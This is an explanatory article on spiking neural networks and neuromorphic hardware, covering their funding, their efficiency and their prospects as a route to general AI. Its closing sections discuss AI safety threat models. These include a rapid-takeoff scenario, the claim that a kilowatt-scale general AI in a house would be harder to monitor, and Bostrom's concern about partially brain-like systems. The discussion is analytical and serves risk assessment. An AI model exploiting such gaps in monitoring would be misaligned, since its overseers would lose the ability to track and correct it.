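The reset also slows a GPU down, because the GPU has to work through the time steps in order. *Substrates & the hardware lottery*, a guide to the spiking-network library spyx, reports that neurons with a reset ran 2 to 21 times slower than neurons without one. However, the neurons took only 21% to 45% as long as the matrix multiplication that followed them, so eliminating their computing time entirely would have saved less than a third of the total. The library's developers ran this test on a consumer GPU. A data-centre GPU multiplies matrices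 much faster, so the neurons probably take up a larger share of the time there.

### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker (2020) introduced the term "hardware lottery" to describe a research idea succeeding because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Deep learning is one of her main examples, since hardware first held it back and later helped it. Backpropagation and convolutional networks both existed by the end of the 1980s, but the processors of the time were poorly suited to them. Hooker calls the years that followed "lost decades", which ended when researchers repurposed chips designed for video games.

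Supporters of spiking networks can cite this history as a precedent. Kudithipudi and colleagues write that neuromorphic computing is on the verge of its own "AlexNet moment", and that the breakthrough might come from a small machine, as AlexNet's did. The parallel is imperfect because spiking networks have not yet proved useful on unsuitable hardware, as convolutional networks had in the 1990s, when banks were already using them to read handwritten cheques.

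Hooker's account predicts that spiking networks should do better on hardware built for them, but will find it harder to catch up as conventional hardware becomes more specialised. By Hooker's figures, a new chip typically cost $30 million to $80 million and took two to three years to develop, and neuromorphic computing was among the riskier approaches that lacked funding. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns of a similar effect within conventional AI, where chips optimised for transformers could hold back text diffusion, a different way of generating text. But it also credits the hardware lottery with speeding up progress by concentrating effort on ideas that existing machines can run.

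Seol (2026), in *The Giant Hippocampus*, goes further and argues that GPUs made the transformer the easiest choice for every task, and that researchers then mistook this convenience for a discovery about intelligence. Running well on a GPU proves neither that a design is the best one nor that a better one exists, and supporters of any failed idea can blame the hardware. Hooker concedes that it is hard to model what would have happened with different machines.

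### The bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) concludes from 70 years of AI research that methods that can use more computation eventually beat methods that rely on their designers' knowledge, because computation keeps getting cheaper. In 1997 a program based on massive search defeated the chess champion Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

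Sutton accepts that built-in knowledge helps at first, but argues that progress later levels off, partly because the knowledge complicates a method and makes it harder to scale. Search and learning are the two methods that seem to improve indefinitely with more computation.

Whether Sutton's warning applies to spiking networks depends on whether copying the brain builds in knowledge. He warns against building in "how we think we think", and his examples are ideas about space, objects and symmetries. A leaky integrate-and-fire neuron contains no such ideas, and a spiking network trained by backpropagation learns from data as a conventional one does. Taken literally, the warning applies more to Nourse and Quinn's movement generator, whose main connections they calculated by hand, than to spiking neurons in general.

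The warning still applies in spirit. Designers often keep the threshold and reset in spiking neurons because brains have something like them, and both make it harder to use large amounts of computation. In *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), a workshop report by Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, the ETH Zurich neuromorphic engineer Tobi Delbruck writes that "slavishly imitating the brain was holding us back", while digital chips kept scaling and engineers could design and manufacture very complex ones.

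Some ideas from the brain lasted in deep learning, seemingly for as long as they helped networks use GPUs and data. Sutton notes that modern vision networks still use convolution, which Fellous and colleagues trace to the visual cortex. Convolution applies one small set of weights across an image, and programmers can easily turn it into matrix multiplication. Seol points out that this structure let networks recognise images with a fraction of the training data that later designs required. But with enough images and computing power, transformers that lack most of this structure caught up, as Sutton would have predicted.

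If neuromorphic chips made computation cheaper, they would help the kind of method that Sutton expects to win, whatever inspired the chips' design. Sutton treats computation as a single commodity, whereas Hooker's history suggests that the market made one kind, dense arithmetic, especially cheap. Both can be right, since methods that use growing computation win, and demand from gamers helped determine which kind of computation grew.

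### How the field explains the delay

Since at least 2013, people who build neuromorphic systems have blamed the market for their field's slower progress. That year, *Finding a roadmap to achieve large neuromorphic hardware systems* attributed the progress of digital processors to commercial demand and urged the neuromorphic field to tap into that demand too. It estimated that the chips for an artificial cortex would cost about $20 million, affordable for a large institution but not for a household.

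By 2017 the neuromorphic field had found a market in deep learning, and much of the field measured its success by whether it could supply very efficient chips for that purpose. IEEE Spectrum titled its article on the subject *Neuromorphic Chips Are Destined for Deep Learning—or Obscurity*. This market put the field in competition with Intel, Nvidia and Google, which could run the same networks on simple, conventional circuits. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, said that TrueNorth's demonstrations used an early and less accurate form of deep learning, and that its energy advantage vanished once accuracy was taken into account. Steve Furber, who led SpiNNaker, said that nobody had shown a high-volume application in which neuromorphic hardware beat the alternative.

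Deep learning also had more people and better tools. The leading neuromorphic conference attracted a few hundred people that year, while deep-learning meetings usually drew many thousands. IBM counted more than 130 TrueNorth users at over 40 institutions. One of them, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had run neural networks on the chip but found it hard to choose a suitable network and transfer it.

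IEEE Spectrum also reported that optimists expected neuromorphic products for server farms in as little as two years, and that Furber was 80% confident the field could supply low-power components for mobile phones within five. Both forecasts now look too hopeful. In 2026 Katti and colleagues still thought data centres were unlikely to install racks of neuromorphic chips beside Nvidia's GPUs soon. Delbruck expects sparse computing based on neuromorphic principles to spread in phones over the next few years, but phones can use those principles without spiking chips.

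Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook at the time, had criticised TrueNorth from the start. In 2014 he told journalists by email that its test with pedestrians and cars would impress nobody in computer vision. In a 2015 interview, he said the chip could have been useful if IBM had not followed biology so closely by using spiking neurons. IBM's next chip, NorthPole, did not use them.

In *What Is Holding Back Neuromorphic Computing?* (Ward-Foxton, 2023), Mike Davies, the director of Intel's neuromorphic laboratory, said that spiking networks could greatly reduce power use and delays, but that they needed dedicated hardware and still faced problems with training and immature software. He added that the best approach isn't necessarily the one closest to biology, and that Loihi 2 had begun to blur the distinction between neuromorphic chips and ordinary AI accelerators.

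According to Kudithipudi and colleagues, deep-learning researchers can leave the details of the GPU to software such as PyTorch, but neuromorphic programmers often have to adapt the same network to each chip because chips differ in the neurons and connections they support. With the available tools, they also have to work close to the level of the circuits. The field lacks both a widely used format for exchanging complete network designs and tools for running large models across many machines. Kudithipudi and colleagues even question whether neurons and synapses are the right building blocks for programmers.

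Quantum computing has attracted billions of dollars, partly because of a mathematical argument that quantum computers can factor large numbers much faster than ordinary ones, which matters for breaking codes. Neuromorphic computing has the brain as proof that it can work, but no comparable theorem about an important problem, and Kudithipudi and colleagues think this has almost certainly hurt investment. Maass proved that one spiking neuron can replace thousands of sigmoid units, but only for detecting equal numbers, a task with little commercial value.

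Muir and Sheik (2025) are more optimistic. They write in *The road to commercial success for neuromorphic technologies* that the field is ready for widespread adoption after "several false starts". Their main reason is that developers can now use open-source tools to train spiking networks with gradients, a method borrowed from deep learning. Digital designs are also replacing analogue ones that were harder to deploy. The remaining problems are how to program general applications and deploy them at scale. Muir and Sheik worked for SynSense, a company that sells neuromorphic chips, so they had an interest in this conclusion.

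### The price of memory

Memory is another obstacle, and here too the mass market has favoured conventional designs. Neuromorphic chips usually store their weights in SRAM, a fast memory on the processor itself. Fellous and colleagues report that each bit of SRAM costs more than 20 times as much as a bit of DRAM, the separate memory that ordinary computers use. The circuits that connect a chip to DRAM are complex, proprietary and expensive, so many university groups cannot obtain them.

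Access to DRAM would solve only part of the problem, because DRAM is most efficient when a chip reads data in a predictable order, and nobody knows in advance which neurons will spike. Fellous and colleagues therefore think that updating a network layer by layer on a fixed schedule may remain the best compromise between cost, speed and efficiency. They also suggest treating a spike as a packet that can carry several bits, which would make it easier to run existing AI models on neuromorphic hardware. A chip that combined both ideas could use cheap memory, but its spikes would no longer be binary and much of its operation would no longer be event-driven.

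### Funding and sales

Public programmes paid for much of the early neuromorphic work. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded TrueNorth through a programme called SyNAPSE, and IBM put its own share at about $53 million. The University of Texas at San Antonio reports a $4 million grant from the US National Science Foundation for THOR, a network that gives researchers access to neuromorphic hardware. The review *In-Sensor-Memory Computing for Post-Von Neumann Intelligence* cites sales figures from the market research firm Yole Group. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that capital spending by Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon is set to reach $725 billion in 2026.

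| Spending or sales | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| SyNAPSE funding for IBM | 2008–2014 | about $53 million |
| Human Brain Project, all activities | 2013–2023 | about €600 million |
| THOR grant | 2024 | $4 million |
| Worldwide sales of neuromorphic sensors and chips | 2024 | $28 million |
| Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta | 2025 | about $410 billion |

At their 2025 rate, the four companies spent as much as IBM's SyNAPSE funding every 68 minutes. The comparison is rough because their capital spending includes buildings and equipment for ordinary cloud services, and the Human Brain Project spent only part of its budget on neuromorphic machines. No reasonable correction for these differences would close the gap.

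Forecasts for the neuromorphic market have far exceeded sales. Kudithipudi and colleagues cite a forecast of $556.6 million for neuromorphic chips by 2026. Yole expects the market to grow from $28 million in 2024 to about $822 million in 2029, nearly doubling every year. At that pace, sales in 2026 would be about $110 million, a fifth of the earlier forecast. Yole's figures also include sensors.

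Intel has kept its neuromorphic programme but has not turned it into a regular product line. *Neuromorphic Computing and Engineering, Next Wave of AI Capabilities*, Intel's overview of the programme, still described it as a research effort in July 2026. The overview features Loihi 2, which dates from 2021, and Hala Point, but names no successor to either. Intel hopes to move from prototypes to products "over the coming years". The overview may not reflect Intel's latest plans, because it still calls Hala Point the world's largest neuromorphic system, although Darwin Monkey overtook it in 2025. Intel says stacks of eight-chip Loihi 2 boards can run AI models with up to a billion parameters, less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size.

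Smaller companies have mostly given up competing with GPUs and aim at sensors instead. In *Is Neuromorphic Computing the Way for AI?* (Electronic Design, August 2026), Sumeet Kumar of the chip company Innatera discussed spiking processors for very low-power devices. Sensors fit the energy calculations, which favour spiking for single streams of data that are quiet most of the time. But this strategy usually leaves training to GPUs and Google's chips, as *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) notes. Neuromorphic companies therefore benefit from better GPUs, but their own sales do little to pay for machines that could train large spiking networks.

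### What different hardware could have changed

The imbalance in funding came too late to explain deep learning's early lead. In 2012, AlexNet, a conventional network, won the ImageNet contest using two GPUs that had cost about $500 each when new. The brain-inspired projects already had DARPA's money and time on one of the world's fastest supercomputers. Gamers had paid to develop AlexNet's hardware, and this indirect subsidy supports Hooker's argument about machines, but most of the money for deep learning came after its results.

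Hardware is also a poor explanation for the gap in accuracy. A GPU simulating a spiking network produces essentially the same outputs as a neuromorphic chip running that network, differing only in speed and energy use. In the scaling study by Saunders and colleagues, spiking networks needed about four times as much training compute to reach a given loss. The study counted operations instead of hours, so the slowness of spiking networks on GPUs did not affect the result. The developers of spyx, who have no obvious reason to understate what spiking networks can do, found that a non-spiking recurrent network generally beat their spiking models on the tasks they tried.

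Supporters of spiking networks can reply that these networks shouldn't be judged on GPUs. Spyx's developers describe two hardware lotteries, in which GPUs and event-driven chips suit opposite kinds of computation. A GPU works best when it does many regular calculations at once, while an event-driven chip benefits from doing nothing between spikes. On an event-driven chip, the reset is also part of the neuron's circuit and needs no extra computation. Spiking networks get neither advantage on a GPU. Operation counts are biased against spiking networks in the same way, because the counts include multiplications by zero.

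A rough calculation shows how much this bias could matter. The six training operations per weight and token split evenly between the forward pass, the weight changes and the error signals. Suppose a machine could skip every silent neuron, and 36% of neurons fire, the rate that Saunders and colleagues' models approached. Each spike needs only an addition, so the first two parts would shrink from two operations each to 0.36. The third would stay at two, because surrogate gradients send errors through silent neurons as well. The total would be

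0.36 + 0.36 + 2 = 2.72

operations instead of six, a saving by a factor of 2.2. Spiking would then multiply the required compute by about 1.8 instead of 4, and the gap with the transformer would shrink from a factor of 14 to about 6. This estimate is generous, since it assumes that every layer receives spikes, which isn't true of these models. A machine designed for spikes could therefore remove a good part of the disadvantage in training, but probably not all of it.

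Hardware may also have influenced which spiking networks exist. Researchers develop spiking neurons and learning rules on GPUs, so they tend to keep the ideas that work there. In a statement for Fellous and colleagues, Jason Eshraghian writes that brilliant ideas from neuroscience get lost because they don't map onto GPUs, and that the field should "crack the hardware lottery". If he is right, the spiking networks in today's comparisons may be poor examples of what spiking networks can do. Existing experiments can't refute this, because nobody has built a neuromorphic machine that can train large networks competitively.

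IBM and Intel could both afford a new chip at the price Hooker gives, and both built spiking ones. IBM then switched to low-precision numbers, and Intel let the neurons of its second chip send whole numbers as well as spikes. But their customers wanted to run networks that had been developed on GPUs, so the hardware lottery influenced even these decisions.

The developers of spyx recommend a compromise for people who don't want to commit to one kind of machine. They suggest a spiking network without a reset, whose weights take only three values. A GPU can train it in parallel, and an event-driven chip could later save work by skipping neurons that aren't firing. Software may also become less of a barrier, since Fellous and colleagues hope that AI will be writing low-level code for neuromorphic chips within five years.

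## Arguments about which route leads to general AI

General AI, often called AGI, would match or exceed humans at most mental tasks. Predictions about which route will reach it first are based mostly on trends and on analogies with the brain.

### Deep learning's head start

Many researchers expect scaled deep learning to reach general AI first, even if a brain-like method would be more efficient. One reason is that capable models attract money, which pays for better chips and larger models. Models that reason step by step can also generate solutions, check them and learn from the ones that worked, so they depend less on text written by people.

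*The Enduring Dominance of Deep Neural Networks* (Ishikawa, 2025) makes this case against spiking networks. Besides spiking networks' known problems with information, training and energy, Ishikawa points out that conventional models can improve in more than one way. In a comparison with equal total computation, a small version of Google's PaLM 2 that used a larger share of its computation to answer beat a model about 14 times its size on some mathematics problems.

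Ishikawa also argues that a faithful copy of the brain would copy its weaknesses, such as limited working memory and slow learning. One example is an image network that reached 75.3% accuracy on ImageNet after 74.7 seconds of training, while people need months or years to learn something comparable. But this compares only elapsed time. The network needed more than a million labelled photographs and a large cluster of GPUs, while a child can learn to recognise dogs from a handful of examples. The argument also applies to copies of human thinking rather than to spiking neurons, since nothing suggests that using units with a threshold and a reset would give a network human biases.

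Ishikawa's paper uses benchmark scores from mid-2025. The best result it cites on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, is 44.4%. The case for conventional models looks stronger now that they have settled open problems in mathematics.

A commenter with a background in neuromorphic AI made a more cautious version of the argument under Berg's *AI researchers announce NeuroAI agenda* (2022), a LessWrong post. The commenter accepted that a brain-like approach might be orders of magnitude more efficient, but guessed that deep learning would still reach AGI first because of its lead in scale and technology. They used to think that the feedback circuits of the sensory cortex were vital, until transformers did similar tasks without them. To the commenter, brain-like methods seemed most useful for sensing and control in low-power devices, where the same power limits would hold back general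 intelligence.

Capital spending by the four big technology companies is about 15,000 times worldwide neuromorphic sales, so a rival to deep learning would probably need to be several orders of magnitude more efficient to catch up on its own budget.

However, brain-inspired research might not have to rely on its own budget. If someone found a brain-like algorithm that ran on GPUs and learned much more from each operation, the large companies could run it on the chips they already own. Their lead is therefore better evidence about who will build general AI than about which algorithm they will use. It also doesn't show that scaling alone is enough.

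### What present models may lack

The opposing view is that general intelligence needs something that brains have and today's models don't. *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2023) argues for this view. Its 27 authors include the deep-learning pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. "NeuroAI" is their name for research that uses neuroscience to improve AI.

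They proposed an "embodied Turing test". In Alan Turing's original test, a machine passes if a judge can't tell its typed conversation from a person's. In the embodied version, an artificial animal passes if it behaves just like the real one, so an artificial beaver would have to build a dam. Researchers would start with worms and work up through flies, fish and rodents to primates. The plan is based on the view that abstract thought is a recent addition to much older skills of perception and movement, so once machines match animals, reaching human intelligence should take fairly little extra work.

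Events since 2023 count against this assumption. Language models reached research-level mathematics without first matching a mouse's physical skill, so abstract reasoning evidently doesn't depend on it. The claim that AI lacks physical skill has held up better. Fellous and colleagues, whose 2026 workshop report shares several authors with the earlier paper, accept that models solve open mathematical problems and that scaling may continue to produce gains, but they point out that no existing system can make an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen.

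Their second example is learning after training. A doctor learns from every patient, but a deployed model's weights usually stay fixed. The model can look up documents or read a long input, but neither changes its weights. Developers can retrain it on new material, though this can damage older abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Brains seem to avoid this with two systems. The hippocampus quickly records individual events, then replays them during sleep to the cortex, which changes slowly and keeps what many events have in common.

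Fellous and colleagues think scaling alone is unlikely to close these gaps. That prediction is the least certain part of their argument, because critics of deep learning have often mistaken a current weakness for a permanent one. Another commenter on Berg's post argued in 2022 that scaling had beaten almost all sceptics' expectations while insights from neuroscience kept becoming less important. The commenter cited a survey in which about 17% of language-processing researchers, probably a record share, thought scaling would solve practically any problem. Berg replied that such trends can level off or reverse. The trend has continued in mathematics and programming, but progress in robotics is harder to judge. Fellous and colleagues mention robots that have learned to walk on natural terrain and drones that race at champion level.

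### Chinese programmes for brain-inspired general AI

Doubts about language models have more official support in China. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025) describes general AI as a top priority in the Communist Party's technology planning. According to *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), the state backs several routes to it at once. For example, a 2023 plan from Beijing's city government dealt mainly with large models but also supported research into how the brain's neurons connect and encode information.

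Hannas and colleagues, who work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), collected the views of leading Chinese scientists. Most of them doubted that language models could reach general AI by themselves, but they disagreed about what to add:

- Tang Jie, founder of the language-model company Zhipu, thought scaling had a long way to go but that models also needed to be embodied in the world.
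- Huang Tiejun, founder of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, wanted to combine large models with embodied learning and brain-inspired AI.
- Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, compared work on large models to climbing Everest when the goal is the moon. In Yuan's *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Zhu recommends modelling human cognition and learning from small amounts of data.
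- Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, was building a platform for general AI from spiking networks, in the belief that AI has to mirror the brain's structure and evolution.

Spiking networks are a small part of this programme. Hannas and colleagues also reviewed 63 research papers and picked out 24 that address the weaknesses of language models. Only three of the 24 mention spiking networks in their titles, and Zeng or the institute's director, Xu Bo, co-wrote each one.

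Xu's institute also produced SpikingBrain, with Xu as a lead author. Xu and the neuroscientist Poo Muming had argued that biologically plausible learning rules, including ones based on spike timing, could improve or even replace backpropagation. Yet SpikingBrain got its knowledge from a conventional model trained by backpropagation. Pan and colleagues justify the project mainly by its efficiency and by the chance to train large models without Nvidia's chips, and they used GPUs from the Chinese company MetaX. They also compare the model's running summaries to human memory, and its specialised sub-networks to the brain's division of labour. These analogies are loose, since conventional language models use both techniques. SpikingBrain is therefore poor evidence that general AI needs anything from the brain.

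Later results have weakened some of the critics' specific claims. Zhu said that large models lacked mathematical reasoning. Hannas and colleagues saw no theoretical basis for expecting reasoning to emerge from better next-word prediction, and thought newer techniques had not solved the problem. Models have since proved new theorems, though only after further training on reasoning, not through word prediction alone. Caixin's commentary *China’s Strategy to Win the AI Race* still described brute-force AI as "hitting a wall" in May 2026, the same month an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture.

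Official support is also weak evidence about the science because the government has political reasons to want an alternative. Zhu's proposed system would have built-in values, and Hannas and colleagues note that this would suit a government worried about models it can't easily censor. Their advice that the United States should fund several approaches doesn't depend on the Chinese critics being right, since a modest investment in alternatives could be sensible insurance even if scaling is the most likely route.

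### Which missing features need spikes

Even if present models lack something important, it may have nothing to do with spikes. Engineers could add most of the proposed features to a conventional network:

| Feature | A conventional version | What spikes might add |
|---|---|---|
| Continual learning | separate fast and slow memories | no clear advantage |
| Embodiment | a network that learns by controlling a robot | fast reflexes on little power |
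| Predicting the results of actions | a model that learns to predict future states | no clear advantage |
| Feedback between brain areas | recurrent connections | no clear advantage |
| Inborn structure | starting weights generated by compact rules | no clear advantage |
| Rich neuron dynamics | units with memories that fade at different speeds | precise timing |

Continual learning shows the difference. Fellous and colleagues suggest testing memories with different speeds as modules inside existing AI systems. A paper by Zhang Tielin and Xu Bo, which is on Hannas and colleagues' list, presents an algorithm that reduces catastrophic forgetting in both conventional and spiking networks. In *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025), Shankar, Pan and colleagues favour general AI based on spikes and on connections that keep changing. But they list lifelong learning without catastrophic forgetting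 as an open challenge, so using spikes evidently doesn't solve it.

The best argument for spikes comes from neuron dynamics. Fellous and colleagues, like Maass, think that the precise timing of spikes carries information. Such timing could matter for locating sounds or reacting to a slipping object, but it is less clear why it would matter for planning a project, where the relevant events are minutes or days apart.

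Today's spiking networks also leave out much of the complexity of real neurons. Ishikawa, otherwise a critic of copying the brain, notes that they tend to ignore the differences between types of neuron, the computations within a neuron's branches, and chemicals such as dopamine that influence learning across whole regions. If general intelligence depends on these features, networks of leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and transformers both lack something it requires.

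Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the Astera Institute, expects brain-like AI to surpass language models, but for reasons that don't depend on spikes. According to Shapira in *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, Byrnes thinks language models will level off before they become truly dangerous, and that the threat will come from "brain-like AGI" based on actor-critic reinforcement learning. In this method, one part of a system chooses actions while another predicts how well things will go. If the outcome is better than predicted, the system becomes more likely to repeat the action. Ordinary networks can already learn this way.

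### What a 20-watt brain proves

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so a physical system can be generally intelligent on that much power. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, call the brain the only universally agreed example of intelligence, though not necessarily the upper limit of intelligence. Huyck and Mitchell (2018), in *CABots and Other Neural Agents*, argue that copying the brain simplifies the search for general AI because the brain's mechanisms are already known to be sufficient. Their agents, built from simulated neurons, could follow simple commands in a virtual world but were far from passing the Turing test.

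Nobody knows which of the brain's mechanisms to copy. Besides using spikes, the brain stores memories in the same synapses that process signals, packs its wiring into three dimensions and starts life with a structure shaped by evolution. Any of these could account for much of its efficiency. Zador and colleagues point out that a neuron uses several orders of magnitude more energy when it spikes than when it is silent, and that neurons in the cortex may typically fire less than once a second. The brain therefore saves energy by using spikes sparingly. Spikes may have evolved partly because they carry signals reliably along nerve fibres, which metal wires do in a different way.

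It is also unclear how much computation the brain does. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, used several methods to estimate how many operations a second would be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software. The method Carlsmith trusts most counts the operations needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce those abilities. For example, with 10¹⁴ synapses, one spike a second through each and ten operations per spike, the total is 10¹⁵ operations a second. Other methods scale up from a part of the brain that engineers can already imitate, or use physical limits on how much computation the brain's 20 watts can support.

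Carlsmith considered 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second a plausible range for matching the human brain, and thought 10¹⁵ would probably be enough. He put the chance that more than 10²¹ are needed at under 10%. These are personal estimates, based partly on conversations with more than 30 experts, and neuroscientists have reached no consensus. The table shows how much power such a computation would take at 10⁻¹² joules per operation, roughly what modern AI chips achieve.

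| Operations per second | Power on today's chips | Compared with the brain |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10 watts | half |
| 10¹⁵ | 1 kilowatt | 50 times |
| 10¹⁷ | 100 kilowatts | 5,000 times |
| 10²¹ | 1 gigawatt | 50 million times |

Across the plausible range for how much the brain computes, ordinary chips would go from already matching its efficiency at the low end to being thousands of times worse at the high end. Nobody can therefore use the 20-watt figure to establish how far conventional hardware falls short without also working out how much the brain computes.

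At Carlsmith's best guess of 10¹⁵ operations per second, one H100 GPU has about enough computing power but too little memory. Storing one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses would take 100 terabytes, the memory of about 1,250 H100s. Carlsmith's figures are for what would probably be enough. A better method might need much less, because the best way for a machine to do a task need not resemble the brain's.

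### Energy for running and energy for learning

Comparisons between the brain's 20 watts and the energy used to train a model often mix up power, which is the rate of energy use, with total energy. Fellous and colleagues estimate that training a leading language model takes about 50 gigawatt-hours. A brain running on 20 watts uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in its first 20 years. By that estimate, training one model takes as much energy as about 14,000 brains use over the same period.

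The gap is large, but two adjustments narrow it. A company can copy a trained model at almost no cost, while every person has to learn from the beginning. If the company runs 14,000 copies, the training energy per copy is about the same as for one brain. The brain also starts with basic wiring that evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and its total doesn't include the energy used in that evolution.

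The same comparison in operations is more favourable to the brain. At Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ operations a second, a brain performs about 6 × 10²³ operations in 20 years, which is about the same as the training compute of DeepMind's Chinchilla. Chinchilla was far less capable than an adult in most respects, even though it had read much more text. If the estimate is roughly right, either the brain has a much better learning algorithm or evolution did much of the learning in advance. This is some of the best evidence that more efficient learning is possible, but it gives no reason to think that spikes are the cause. The estimate could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction.

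A spiking chip that ran a trained model on 20 watts would match only half of the brain's achievement, because the brain also learns on that power. Training can take far more computation than running the finished model. Carlsmith gives the example of a conventional image network that needed about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture and about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times more. Most neuromorphic chips run networks that GPUs have trained, so their low power use is little evidence of how much energy a machine would need to acquire general intelligence.

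### Mortal computation

Geoffrey Hinton, one of AlexNet's creators, argues in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023) that the most brain-like hardware would have a serious drawback. Digital computers use a lot of energy to make every chip behave identically, which allows the same model to run on any of them. Analogue circuits could use much less if each chip learned to work with its own quirks, but the knowledge would then be tied to that chip and lost when the chip failed. Hinton calls this mortal computation.

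Suppose an analogue chip stores a weight as an electrical conductance. Because of small manufacturing differences, the same setting might produce a weight of 0.48 on one chip and 0.53 on another. A network that learned on the first chip would have adapted to 0.48, along with millions of other small deviations. Copying its settings to the second chip would produce a different network, which might not work.

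Digital models don't have this problem, which means multiple copies can learn together. If four copies study different data and compute changes of +0.02, −0.01, +0.04 and +0.03 for the same weight, the system averages them and adds 0.02 to the weight in every copy. Each copy then benefits from data that only the others have seen. Hinton says this sharing is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

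Analogue machines would have to teach one another much as people do, with the student imitating the teacher's answers. A word chosen from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most about 16 bits of information, whereas a single exchange of weight changes in a large digital model can involve billions of numbers. The teacher would convey more if it also gave the probability it assigned to each alternative, but Hinton still expects teaching to be slow.

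Learning on analogue chips is hard as well. Backpropagation requires knowing accurately how each part of the network affects the output, which is hard to determine on an unpredictable chip. In 2022 Hinton proposed an alternative, the Forward-Forward algorithm. It shows the network real and false examples, and each layer adjusts its own weights to respond strongly to the real ones and weakly to the false ones. According to *Beyond Backpropagation* (2025), the method normally needs several forward passes to produce an answer and can be sensitive to its settings, and Hinton had difficulty adapting it to convolutional networks. Hinton acknowledged in 2023 that backpropagation scales much better than any method yet found for analogue hardware.

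Hinton concluded that large-scale digital computation is probably far better than biology at acquiring knowledge. His conclusion carries some weight because he had tried to develop the brain-like alternative. Still, the trade-off may be less strict than the word "mortal" suggests. Engineers could add circuits that read out signals inside an analogue chip, train a digital model to reproduce those signals, and then copy the digital model freely. The measurements would take time and use up some of the energy savings, but engineers might need to make them only once for each useful network.

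Hinton's argument also doesn't apply to most of today's large neuromorphic systems. Loihi 2 and SpiNNaker2 are digital, so their weights can be copied exactly from one chip to another, which is the advantage Hinton considers decisive. But they don't have the energy savings of analogue circuits.

### What success would look like on each route

The routes differ in who could follow them and how much notice everyone else would get. The following comparison is necessarily speculative.

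| Route | Computation and energy | Likely warning |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled deep learning | very high for training | years of visible progress, though the last steps could be fast |
| A brain-like algorithm on ordinary chips | possibly low | perhaps only days to months |
| Spiking networks on digital chips | low for running, unknown for training | probably years, to design and build enough chips |
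| Analogue chips that learn individually | very low per chip | probably years, because knowledge spreads slowly |
| Whole brain emulation | probably very high at first | probably decades, with simpler animals first |

Scaling is easier to monitor than the alternatives because few organisations can afford the chips, and large data centres are hard to hide. Fellous and colleagues' long-term goal for neuromorphic computing, which they place 10 to 20 years away, is a machine that uses less than a kilowatt and performs like today's large computing clusters. A general AI could run on such a machine in an ordinary house, where it would be harder to monitor.

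*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) discusses the scenario with the shortest warning. A small team discovers a powerful algorithm, and its system goes from unimpressive to superhuman within days, weeks or months, using very little computation. The obvious objection is that someone would already have found such an algorithm if it existed. Byrnes concedes that technologies with huge profit potential rarely make sudden leaps that could have happened years earlier, but gives a few exceptions, including a new shape of baseball bat in 2025 and wheels on suitcases.

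These exceptions are weak support for Byrnes's scenario, because few people were looking for a better suitcase, whereas thousands of researchers have looked for better learning algorithms and neuroscientists have studied the brain for more than a century. The comparison between Chinchilla and a human upbringing is stronger support, since it suggests that there may be a lot left to find. The scenario depends on a discovery about learning, not on new hardware.

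### Whole brain emulation and partial imitation

Whole brain emulation means scanning a particular brain in enough detail to build a working copy of it in software. If it succeeded, the copy would have the original's memories and personality. Spiking AI has a different aim and borrows only a simplified neuron from biology, so engineers can build a spiking network without scanning a brain. An emulation could also run on conventional chips. IBM's 2012 simulation was large, but it wasn't an emulation because it didn't reproduce any individual's brain wiring.

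Brain emulation is still far away. Scientists have mapped the brain of a fruit fly, which has roughly 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons. Fellous and colleagues stress that researchers need more than a wiring diagram to reproduce behaviour. They also need to know how the neurons respond and how the brain controls its body. Fellous and colleagues think a coarse copy of a mouse brain is feasible within five years and set a working copy of a human brain as a 20-year goal. The Human Brain Project's failure to meet its early ambitions is a reason to treat such dates with caution.

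The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a partial imitation of the brain could be less safe than either a full emulation or an AI designed from first principles. An accurate emulation would inherit human values along with human abilities, and the makers of a designed system might understand it well enough to prove something about its behaviour. A system that copied the brain's learning methods but not its values, and that its makers did not fully understand, would have neither safeguard. Bostrom also worried that research on emulation would lead to partial imitation first, because engineers could use discoveries about the brain before they could copy a whole one.

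In this debate, "neuromorphic AI" means AI with most of its functions copied from the human brain, the definition given in LessWrong's *Neuromorphic AI*. SpikingBrain doesn't fit this definition because its behaviour comes mostly from an ordinary language model. A chip doesn't fit it just by sending spikes. Bostrom's warning applies much more directly to the kind of system Byrnes expects, which could run on GPUs without spikes.

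One reply to Bostrom is that the designed AI he considered safer has not been built. Today's leading systems learn their behaviour from data, and their developers don't fully understand them either. Partial imitation of the brain therefore has to be compared with scaled deep learning, which also lacks proofs of safety. Language models have the advantage of learning from a huge record of human thought, though a model can learn about human values without adopting them.

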